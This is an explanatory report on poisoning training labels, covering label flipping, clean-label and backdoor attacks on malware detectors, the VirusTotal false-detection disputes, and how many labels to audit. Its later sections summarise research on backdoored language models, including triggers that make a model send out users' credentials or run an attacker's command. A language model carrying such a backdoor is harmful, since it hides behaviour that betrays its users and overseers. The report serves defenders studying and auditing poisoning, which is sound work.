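# Checking Training Labels for Poisoning: Audits, Second Reviews, Their Costs, and What Security Buyers Can Do

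## How training labels are poisoned, and which attacks a label check can see

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later ones on malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Many of these attacks corrupt labels, the answers attached to the training examples. The natural defence is a label audit, a planned check of whether those answers are right. It works against some forms of poisoning but does nothing against others.

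### How a detector learns from labels

A malware detector is a classifier that labels each file "malicious" or "benign". The vendor, the company that trains and sells the detector, collects files that are already labeled, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels.

Suppose the detector measures only the percentage of a file's content that is compressed or encrypted (malware authors often compress their code to hide it). The vendor trains it on three files labeled "benign", which score 10, 20 and 30, and three labeled "malicious", which score 70, 80 and 90. The algorithm puts a cutoff at 50, halfway between the highest benign score and the lowest malicious one, so the detector classifies a new file that scores 60 as malicious. Real detectors use hundreds or thousands of measurements and train on far more files, but they depend on labels in the same way, because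 the algorithm learns what malware is only from them.

### What the attacker alters

In label flipping, the attacker changes a training file's label and leaves the file as it was. Changing one label can be enough to let malware through. If the attacker labels the malicious file that scores 70 "benign", the highest benign score becomes 70, the lowest malicious score is 80, and the cutoff moves to 75. New malware that scores 60 then passes.

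Clean-label poisoning has a similar effect without changing any labels. The attacker takes the harmless file that scored 30 and pads it with compressed data until it scores 66. The file is still harmless, so the label "benign" is still correct, but the cutoff moves to 68 and the malware at 60 passes again. NIST calls this a realistic threat and gives malware detection as its example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside tools supply the label, so the attacker controls only the file.

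The remaining form of poisoning alters both the file and its label. The attacker copies the malicious file that scores 90, inserts a rare string of characters, and gets the copy into the training set labeled "benign". No single cutoff now fits all seven files. But if the detector also records whether the string is present, the rule "malicious above 50, unless the string is there" fits all seven, and a sufficiently flexible algorithm can learn it. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that this flexibility is an implicit assumption of the attack, because the model has to learn the attacker's task as well as its own.

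NIST applies "label flipping" to any training example that an adversary supplies with a wrong label, including a newly made one. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats inserting wholly fabricated examples as a separate method. The difference hardly matters to someone checking labels, since a fabricated file has a right or wrong label like any other.

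### What the attacker wants

The same alteration can serve different purposes. Some attackers want a general loss of accuracy, which NIST calls an availability attack because it can leave the system useless to everyone. In the 2008 work on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate messages. Label flipping can also cause a general loss of accuracy, though NIST notes that it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples. An availability attack is the easiest kind for a vendor to notice without checking any labels, because the vendor can measure the drop in clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary, untampered test inputs.

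A targeted attack aims to cause one or a few chosen mistakes while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. Cina and colleagues give the example of a company that sends people spam mentioning a competitor's name until their spam filters start to discard the competitor's genuine promotions. An attacker who controls the labels can easily carry out a targeted attack by inserting several examples with the desired wrong answer, which the model then learns. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the harder case, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. Other attacks target a whole subpopulation, which for a malware detector might be every file of one malware family. NIST reports that Jagielski and colleagues have proved an impossibility result for defenders against these subpopulation attacks.

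A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 with a traffic-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a yellow sticker was on it. In the malware example, the trigger is the rare string, and the attacker must put it into each new piece of malware as well as into the training files. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Researchers judge them by the attack success rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on targeted inputs. A backdoored detector can have both a very high attack success rate and excellent clean accuracy, so the vendor's usual tests are little help in finding the backdoor.

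### What a check on the labels can find

A label check tests whether each example's label is correct. A competent reviewer can in principle catch a flipped label, even when the attacker has also altered the example. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" is mislabeled whether or not the reviewer notices the sticker that serves as the trigger. Cina and colleagues describe later backdoors whose triggers are invisible and differ from one image to the next. A reviewer looking for the trigger will miss these, but can still find the wrong label if the attacker has changed it.

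A label check cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. The padded file in the example is harmless and labelled "benign", so even ten reviewers with perfect judgment would confirm the label. The two spam attacks above would also have passed a label audit, because every poisoned message really was spam. Malware classifiers are vulnerable too, as Severi and colleagues showed in work that NIST summarises. They planted clean-label backdoors in several kinds of classifier, using collections of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

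Label checks still help against an attacker who could use either wrong labels or a clean-label backdoor. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, according to NIST, so a vendor that reliably removes wrong labels pushes the attacker towards a method that needs more of them. How many more depends on the system, and this may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can submit thousands of files.

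A label check has two further limits. It can't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake by a person or an antivirus tool, because it tests only whether the label is right. The reviewer also has to know the right label, which is harder to determine for a program than for a picture of a stop sign. How well people can do this is an empirical question.

### What counts as a label in a language model

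Language models produce text instead of choosing between two answers, and only some stages of their training use labels. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. The next word comes from the text itself, and no person or tool has judged it to be the right one. A planted web page therefore has no label to check. The developer can filter such text or trace where it came from. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends work on provenance, filtering and validation, probably together with continual monitoring of the model's output.

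Labels enter a language model's training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of an instruction and a response, and the label is the approved response. In training from human feedback, people compare responses, and the label is the one they prefer. A reviewer can check both kinds of label by asking whether the response deserved approval or preference. That question is more subjective than whether a file is malware. Two honest reviewers may prefer different answers, so an attacker can more easily pass off a flipped preference as a matter of taste.

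The best-known recent result concerns the stage of training that uses no labels. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that 250 tampered documents are enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise. A label audit would not find the 250 documents, because they have no labels.

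Outsiders who poison data at this stage cannot control whether their text survives filtering or gets into the training set. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the method to "spray and pray", but it also cites a case in which a person known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories. Fine-tuning and feedback data come mostly from private sources, so an insider is more likely than an outsider to poison them. *AI Integrity* judges that developers probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, since they expect poisoning from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff and contractors. This judgment does not rest on a measurement, but if it is right, developers give less scrutiny to the part of a language model's training data where label checks could help.

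### Measuring a check

Whatever the data, a check marks some examples as suspect and lets the rest through. Suppose that a vendor has 10,000 files, that an attacker has poisoned 100 of them, and that the check gives these counts:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the check catches (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-flag rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (80 of 278, or about 29%). Overall accuracy is of little use because a check that flagged nothing would be correct on 99% of the files. "Clean" in the table means free of tampering, so some of the 198 may have been mislabelled by accident, and the vendor would still want to correct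 those.

A label check's recall depends on which attacks are in the test. If 40 of the 100 poisoned files are clean-label, a flawless label check catches only the other 60, for a recall of 60%. A vendor that tested the same check only on flipped labels would measure 100%. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

Precision depends on how much poison there is to find. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-flag rate and *p* for the poisoned share of the data. Then

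precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.01, this gives the 29% above. If the attacker has poisoned only 10 files in 10,000, *p* is 0.001 and precision falls to about 4%. The check then flags roughly 208 files, and somebody has to look through the 200 that aren't poisoned to find the 8 that are.

There is little evidence of how common poisoning is outside the laboratory. The most quotable figure comes from a poll of 3,001 security managers in the US and the UK, 26% of whom said their organisation had been a victim, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). The polling firm Censuswide ran it for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform and so has an interest in the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* covers the same poll, so it adds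 no independent support. The figure could be too low, because managers can report only what they have noticed and a good targeted attack is hard to notice, or too high, because some may have counted incidents that did not involve training data.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community of 46,000 followers devoted to poisoning. The success it reports is a false story about Donald Trump's death that appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can repeat a page the system has just fetched without any effect on a model's training, so this example doesn't show that training data was poisoned.

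NIST, by contrast, considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The few documented cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Attackers could poison all three because the systems kept learning from new data after release. For language models in use, Hershkovitz describes attacks on the training stages as "largely theoretical", although the same memorandum's summary says that poisoning is no longer hypothetical. The formula requires the share of poisoned examples within one training set. Neither NIST's cases nor the poll provides that figure, since the poll's 26%, even if exact, is a share of organisations.

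## Tracing where a malware detector's labels come from

A vendor that wants to check its labels first needs to list where they come from and who could influence each source. Making this list takes some work for a malware detector, because a single label can depend on an anonymous uploader, dozens of antivirus companies and a counting rule the vendor chose.

### From an uploaded file to a training label

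Many malware labels come from VirusTotal, Google's online scanning service. Anyone can upload a file, and VirusTotal runs it through engines from more than 70 security companies. An engine is the part of an antivirus product that examines a file and returns a verdict. Many engines rely on signatures, which are digital fingerprints or stretches of code from known malware.

The engines often disagree, so a vendor that wants one label per file needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The usual rule is a voting threshold, under which a file counts as malicious if at least *t* engines flag it. Suppose the threshold is 5 and someone uploads a new program on 1 March, when 2 of 70 engines flag it. The program enters the training set as "benign". By June, 9 engines flag it, so the same rule would now label it "malicious", but a vendor that read the verdicts only in March is still training on the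 old label.

Several parties influenced that label. The uploader chose the file, and the antivirus companies determined the verdicts. VirusTotal decided which engines to run, and the vendor picked the threshold and the day it read the result.

There is no standard threshold for how many VirusTotal engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal. In 50 of them, one flag was enough to label a file malicious. Another 9 required between two and four flags, and 15 required five or more. Ten papers counted only a hand-picked group of reputable engines, but the groups differed between papers and had no clear selection criterion. Of the 115 papers, 104 recorded the verdicts only once. The survey covers academic research, and commercial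 vendors may well be more careful.

### Why verdicts keep changing

An antivirus company can write a signature only for malware it knows about, so the verdicts on a new file depend partly on how soon each company analyzes it. Companies also withdraw detections that turn out to be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal and had them rescanned every day for about 13 months. They recorded about 2.6 million changes of verdict across 65 engines. About two thirds followed an update to the engine. Another 15% came from engines that had not changed between one day's scan and the next, and the researchers could not explain these. In more than half of all the changes, the engine returned to its earlier verdict almost at once.

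Waiting for every engine to settle is therefore impractical. After 50 days, only about 9% of the files had verdicts that no engine changed again before the study ended. The combined label is much steadier with a sensible threshold. With a threshold of one, 42% of the files were labelled "benign" on some days and "malicious" on others. The figure fell to 3% with a threshold of two and stayed below 10% for thresholds up to 31, then rose to 30% at a threshold of 40. The single flag that 50 papers relied on is thus a particularly unstable choice. The researchers picked the files so that half had at least one flag on the first day, which means the percentages describe fairly suspicious files, not uploads in general. They also warn that a steady label can still be wrong.

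The accuracy of these labels also changes over time. *Maat* (2020) compared thresholds on Android apps that people had labeled by hand. For recent apps, a threshold of three or four flags gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one flag or half of all engines, but the accuracy of such fixed rules fluctuated within four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), which draws on the same collection, attributes part of this fluctuation to VirusTotal itself. Between September and November 2019, VirusTotal removed engines from its reports on two of the apps that those engines had correctly flagged, although no antivirus company had changed its verdict on either app.

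*Maat* points out that VirusTotal does not rescan its stored apps automatically. Someone has to request a new scan, and the daily quota on academic accounts makes that slow for a large collection. An old label can therefore stay in a training set long after the antivirus engines have changed their verdicts. These changes can also bias measurements of detector performance, according to *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry*.

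The delay matters for poisoning because it lets an attacker introduce wrong labels without tampering with anything except the malware itself. Malware that no engine recognises yet counts as "benign" under any threshold, so a vendor that labels files on the day they appear will train on some malware labelled as benign.

### Engines that copy one another

A voting threshold is reassuring only if the engines' votes are independent. Suppose five engines each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all five will flag the same harmless file about once in 10 billion files. If four of them copy the fifth, all five will wrongly flag one harmless file in 100, and a threshold of five will protect the vendor no better than a threshold of one.

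Real engines fall somewhere in between. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that names malware families, lists the main reasons products agree: some companies license their engines to others, some products have the same owner, and some copy other products' results. Zhu and colleagues saw the effect in their daily scans, where six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, gave almost identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files. A mistake shared by those six would pass a threshold of five even if no other engine agreed.

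The same researchers looked for engines whose verdicts changed shortly after another engine's had changed in the same direction. A few, including AegisLab and Comodo, tended to follow many others. Timing alone can't prove copying, since two companies may receive the same malware in the same week and each analyse it properly. But a vendor can correct for the correlation without knowing its cause. The ClarAVy software counts products with a known relationship as a single vote when they give the same answer. This corrects only for known relationships, and Joyce and colleagues say that other causes of correlation remain poorly understood.

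### Kaspersky, VirusTotal and the false detections

Antivirus companies argued about copied verdicts long before researchers measured them. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 engines flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale for a press event in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff made 20 clean files, added a fake detection for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's own research site, Securelist. Later accounts muddle the numbers. Reuters (2015) mentioned only the ten files, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributed those ten to the magazine, but a Kaspersky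 Lab statement (2015) confirms the total of 20.

The experiment did not clearly establish that 14 companies had copied Kaspersky. ESET, a rival that had flagged none of the files, replied in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had detected only one or two of them, and that at least one product had marked them as "suspicious", not malicious. Kaspersky conceded that some engines may also have flagged the files independently. The ten files without a fake detection should have helped distinguish copying from coincidence, but Kaspersky's post gave no result for them. The two companies then largely settled their dispute. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each company agreed that a false detection can spread from one vendor to the next and that nobody should use VirusTotal to validate samples.

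Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first. A week later half of all products did, although Dr.Web never flagged them. This is one executive's recollection of a test on two files, but it fits the magazine's result.

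The dispute escalated in August 2015, when Reuters reported allegations from two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had secretly gone beyond experiments. They said that for more than ten years, and most intensively between 2009 and 2013, company researchers had worked out how to make rivals' products flag legitimate files. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

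Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign. Its co-founder called the accusations "complete nonsense" in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015) and described the company as a victim. He wrote that in November 2012 its products had flagged legitimate software from Steam, Mail.ru and QQ after an unknown party spent months feeding altered copies into the industry's sharing channels.

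Two weeks after its first story, Reuters quoted emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to wish for this kind of revenge on AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine. Even if they are genuine, they don't prove that he acted on that wish, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible.

There is much stronger evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems wrongly classified a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. Two Microsoft employees, Jia and Batchelder (2013), say in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had fed the systems hundreds of specially made clean files the day before. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Batchelder and Jia (2013) say in *Immunity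 from antimalware automation attacks* that thousands of such files were arriving every month by October 2013. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the March attack.

The industry tightened its checks afterwards. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the waves of bad samples stopped after the company installed filters and improved its engine, and security executives said that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict on trust. In February 2015 VirusTotal began collecting files directly from software makers so that it could warn antivirus companies whose engines flagged them. *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (Grooten, 2015) reported that the project found more than 6,000 false detections in its first week, with Microsoft as the only contributor. Most of those may have been honest mistakes, but they are still a useful indication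 of how many wrong labels a vendor can find by comparing antivirus verdicts with evidence from another source.

### Label spoofing in Android malware data

The attacks of 2013 misled the systems that antivirus companies use to create their own detections. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack they call label spoofing would affect machine-learning detectors that train on antivirus verdicts. The attacker alters a harmless app so that antivirus engines flag it as malware. As in clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the file, but here the label the engines supply is false.

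The researchers first tested whether this would work on real engines. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal with a public note that these were research samples. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps rebuilt without the alteration. No engine flagged any of them, so rebuilding alone did not trigger the flags. VirusTotal deleted the 160 samples at the researchers' request.

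Thirteen flags meet most thresholds in use, but not a rule that requires half of all engines to flag a file. *Maat* found that rule less accurate on recent apps than a threshold of three or four. Removing copied votes might not help either, because unrelated engines can all make the same mistake about the same file.

The researchers simulated the rest of the study to avoid contaminating public data. They took about 41,000 Android apps, half harmless and half malicious, and trained five detectors on four fifths of them. To imitate successful spoofing, they relabeled some of the harmless training apps as "malicious". The number relabeled ranged from 328 apps, or 1% of the training set, to 6,575, or 20%. Three detectors used a set of measurements called Drebin, which records an app's permissions, the system functions it uses and the network addresses it contains. The other two used MaMaDroid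 and MalScan, which describe how the functions in an app call one another. The table gives the average percentage of malware that each detector caught over ten runs, with its cutoff set so that 1% of harmless apps caused a false alarm.

| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Drebin | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Boosted decision trees, Drebin | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
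| Neural network, Drebin | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

Poisoning 1% of the data did little damage here, despite the paper's claim that so small a share can cripple various models. The results look worse under a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps. The neural network then fell from 55% to 43% with 1% of the data poisoned, but that drop is within its normal variation between runs. Poisoning 10% clearly harmed the linear model and the neural network. The boosted trees held up well, so the choice of model matters as well as the quality of the labels. Poisoning 10% would be hard for an attacker if the vendor draws its training files from a very large pool of uploads.

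The targeted version of the attack needs far less poisoned data. The researchers added five simulated variants of the TikTok app, labeled "malicious", which made up 0.015% of the training set. With the cutoff at 1% false alarms, four of the five detectors then classified the genuine TikTok app as malware in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Their performance on other apps barely changed. With the stricter cutoff, the linear model resisted even 1,000 variants, while the two random forests still failed in 80% or 90% of runs with only five. The experiment covers a single target app, and the variants were sets of measurements, not working apps. Still, it implies that a vendor's detector could block one company's product even if almost all of its training labels were correct.

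Lan and colleagues also tried a filter that compares each app's label with the labels of the most similar apps. It mostly failed against 100 TikTok variants, which succeeded in at least 80% of runs at the 1% cutoff. The variants resembled one another and carried the same wrong label, so each label appeared correct when compared with its neighbours' labels. The filter also damaged some unpoisoned detectors. In its more aggressive setting, it reduced the share of malware that the MaMaDroid detector caught from 85% to 70%.

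Running a spoofed app through VirusTotal again would probably produce the same wrong label, so the vendor needs another kind of evidence. It could check the developer's digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the app. The researchers suggest that antivirus companies could use signatures to keep lists of genuine apps, although this would cover only some legitimate software.

### When the labels are right and the detector is still compromised

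The clean-label backdoors that Severi and colleagues planted in 2021 work even against a vendor that has recorded where every label came from. The attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs. The engines correctly find no malware in them, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.

Antivirus companies often take training files from shared feeds such as VirusTotal and ReversingLabs, and users supply much of what those feeds contain. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, a 2019 conference talk, identified these feeds as a way for attackers to poison training data. In its tests on EMBER, a public collection of data about Windows programs, poisoning a small proportion of the training examples let a large share of malware evade the detector while barely affecting its ordinary performance.

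A vendor tracing its sources should record who supplied each file as well as who supplied its label. If a few new accounts submitted hundreds of harmless programs with the same unusual feature, those files deserve a closer look, even if every label is correct. A careful attacker can spread the submissions over many accounts, so the absence of a suspicious pattern among submitters is only weak evidence that the files are safe to train on.

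### A source register

The vendor can record all of this in a source register, a table with one row for each place its labels come from. The example below uses an invented vendor with 10,000 training files and made-up shares, but the types of source are real.

| Source | Share of labels | Who can write to it | Delay | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, with a voting threshold | 60% | Anyone can upload a file; more than 70 companies supply verdicts | Verdicts can change for months | None |
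| Community malware collection | 10% | Outside researchers and companies that submit samples | None at first; corrections may come later | VirusTotal scan only |
| App store, with every app taken as benign | 20% | Any developer whose app passes the store's checks | Until the store finds and removes a bad app | The store's own checks |
| Clean files direct from software makers | 8% | The software maker's staff | None | The maker's digital signature |
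| The vendor's own analysts | 2% | The vendor's staff | Hours or days per file | A colleague's review of some files |

MalwareBazaar, a community collection, received 635,000 different malware samples between September 2020 and November 2023, according to *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024). The delay in the last row is based on the time that Joyce and colleagues give for fully analyzing one malicious file. Because this analysis takes so long, the vendor's own analysts supply few labels.

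Outsiders can put files into the sources behind 90% of this vendor's labels. That figure alone would be alarming, but the column on confirmation is more useful for deciding what to do. The vendor confirms the community collection's samples by scanning them with VirusTotal, so the collection isn't a second source of evidence, and 70% of the labels depend on the same antivirus engines. If the vendor later wants software as a deliberate second check, neither running those engines again nor using a different scanning product that licenses one of them would make the confirmation independent.

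The cheapest improvement is to compare the files that VirusTotal's engines flag with clean files from software makers, as VirusTotal did in 2015. An exact match would expose an ordinary false detection. A spoofed app would not match, because the attacker has altered it. The vendor could instead look for flagged files that closely resemble a known clean file but lack its digital signature. Real malware also often hides inside copies of popular apps, so someone would still have to examine what each file does.

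For each file behind the table, the vendor should also keep the submission date, the scan date, the engines that flagged it and the threshold used. With these details, the vendor can recalculate a label when an engine disappears or two antivirus companies merge. The dates also help after an attack. Microsoft's altered files arrived one day before its false detections, and a vendor in that position with dated records could start by examining every label from the day the files arrived.

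## Deciding how many labels to check at random

A vendor with a source register knows where wrong labels could have entered its training set, but it has to check the labels to find out whether any did. Fully analyzing each file is slow, so the vendor can usually check only a sample. If the sample is random, the vendor can calculate its chance of missing an attack without knowing how the attack works.

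### The chance of missing every poisoned file

Suppose a training set contains *N* files, *k* of them poisoned, and the vendor checks *n* files chosen at random. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every poisoned file in the sample. Each poisoned file has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all *k* escape is about

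P(miss all) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

The formula slightly overstates the chance of missing every poisoned file, because the vendor never draws the same file twice. In the earlier example of 10,000 files with 100 poisoned, a sample of 100 misses them all 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 does so about 5% of the time.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned file, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

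*n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)) ≈ 3*N*/*k*.

The 3 in 3*N*/*k* is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996, and the approximation is good once *k* is above about 30. A sample of this size contains three poisoned files on average. A vendor that wants a 99% chance of finding at least one needs about 4.6*N*/*k* checks, roughly 50% more.

The vendor has to draw individual files, not whole batches. If all the poison arrived in one upload and the vendor picks 1% of uploads to check in full, it has a 99% chance of missing all of it.

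### What a clean sample shows

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is about (1 − *e*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find no errors, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". After 300 checks with no errors, for example, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its labels are wrong.

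The 95% means that if 1% or more of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong labels at most one time in 20. It is not the chance that the data are free of poison. In a set of a million files, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 wrong labels.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that this kind of shortcut, which treats each checked file as if it went back into the pool, is suitable only when the sample is less than a tenth of the data. For larger samples, they recommend the exact calculation, which uses the hypergeometric distribution.

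### A fixed share or a fixed number

The table gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned file. If the attacker has to poison 1% of the files, *k* grows in proportion to *N*, and the number of checks stays about the same. If 250 poisoned files are enough whatever the size of the training set, the vendor has to check about 1.2% of the data, so the number of checks grows with *N*.

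| Files in the training set | 1% poisoned | 250 poisoned | 250 poisoned, reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 296 | 120 | 149 |
| 1 million | 300 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |
| 1 billion | 300 | about 12 million | about 15 million |

The last column drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer's recall is *r*, a poisoned file is caught only if it is in the sample and the reviewer recognises it, so *n*/*N* becomes *rn*/*N*:

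P(miss all) ≈ (1 − *rn*/*N*)^*k*.

The required sample is then about 3*N*/(*rk*). Compared with perfect recall, a recall of 80% makes the sample a quarter larger, and a recall of 50% doubles it. Human reviewers' recall has to be measured.

Very small attacks are much harder to find. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, five TikTok variants were hidden among about 33,000 training apps. With *k* = 5, even a perfect reviewer would have to check 45% of the apps for a 95% chance of finding at least one variant. A reviewer with 80% recall would have to check 56%, and one with 40% recall would have less than a 95% chance even after checking every app.

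The formula also assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent, which is optimistic when one attacker made all the poisoned files. Suppose the reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing the attacker's trick, and will otherwise miss every poisoned file. Then the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however large the sample. A larger sample also doesn't help against clean-label poisoning.

### Evidence that the number stays nearly fixed

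In a dataset of a million files, the vendor needs 40 times as many checks if the attacker needs a fixed 250 files as it would if the attacker needed 1% of the data, or 10,000 files. The main evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

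The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Because these pretraining documents had no labels, the result supports only the calculation for a fixed *k*. The same paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to a label audit because their examples do have labels. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depended on the training settings, and on the smallest set it rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which controls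 how far each training step changes the model. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold, even for simple attacks.

The result has other limits. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In a test of the language-switching backdoor, further training on correct examples removed most or nearly all of the effect. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

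*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but suggests that harder behaviours need more of them. The researchers fine-tuned a model 161 times on different mixtures of clean examples and examples that taught the model to send out a user's credentials. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Against an attacker who needs 750 examples, the vendor has to check only 0.4% of the data. However, the researchers varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so their result is weak evidence about very large training sets.

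Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the final model did so for 1.4% of the prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the figure was 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Because the researchers kept the amount of training text constant, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

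*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data can make poisoning worse in some cases. The researchers trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. The classifier called 9.8% of these a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

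They argue that the clean images let the classifier learn that the patch, not the digit, goes with the answer "7". The effect has limits. In a language-model version, the attack still needed about 500 poisoned examples, and diluting them very heavily with clean data weakened it again. But a vendor can't assume that buying more clean files will stop the attack. It also can't clear a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong.

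For other attacks, the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss in language models' ability to predict clean text followed a power law in the poisoned share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments shifted how often a small model preferred the attacker's favoured answer by 3 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and by nearly 19 points at 0.1%. An attacker who wants a general loss of quality probably has to poison more files as the training set grows, so the 1% column of the table is the better guide.

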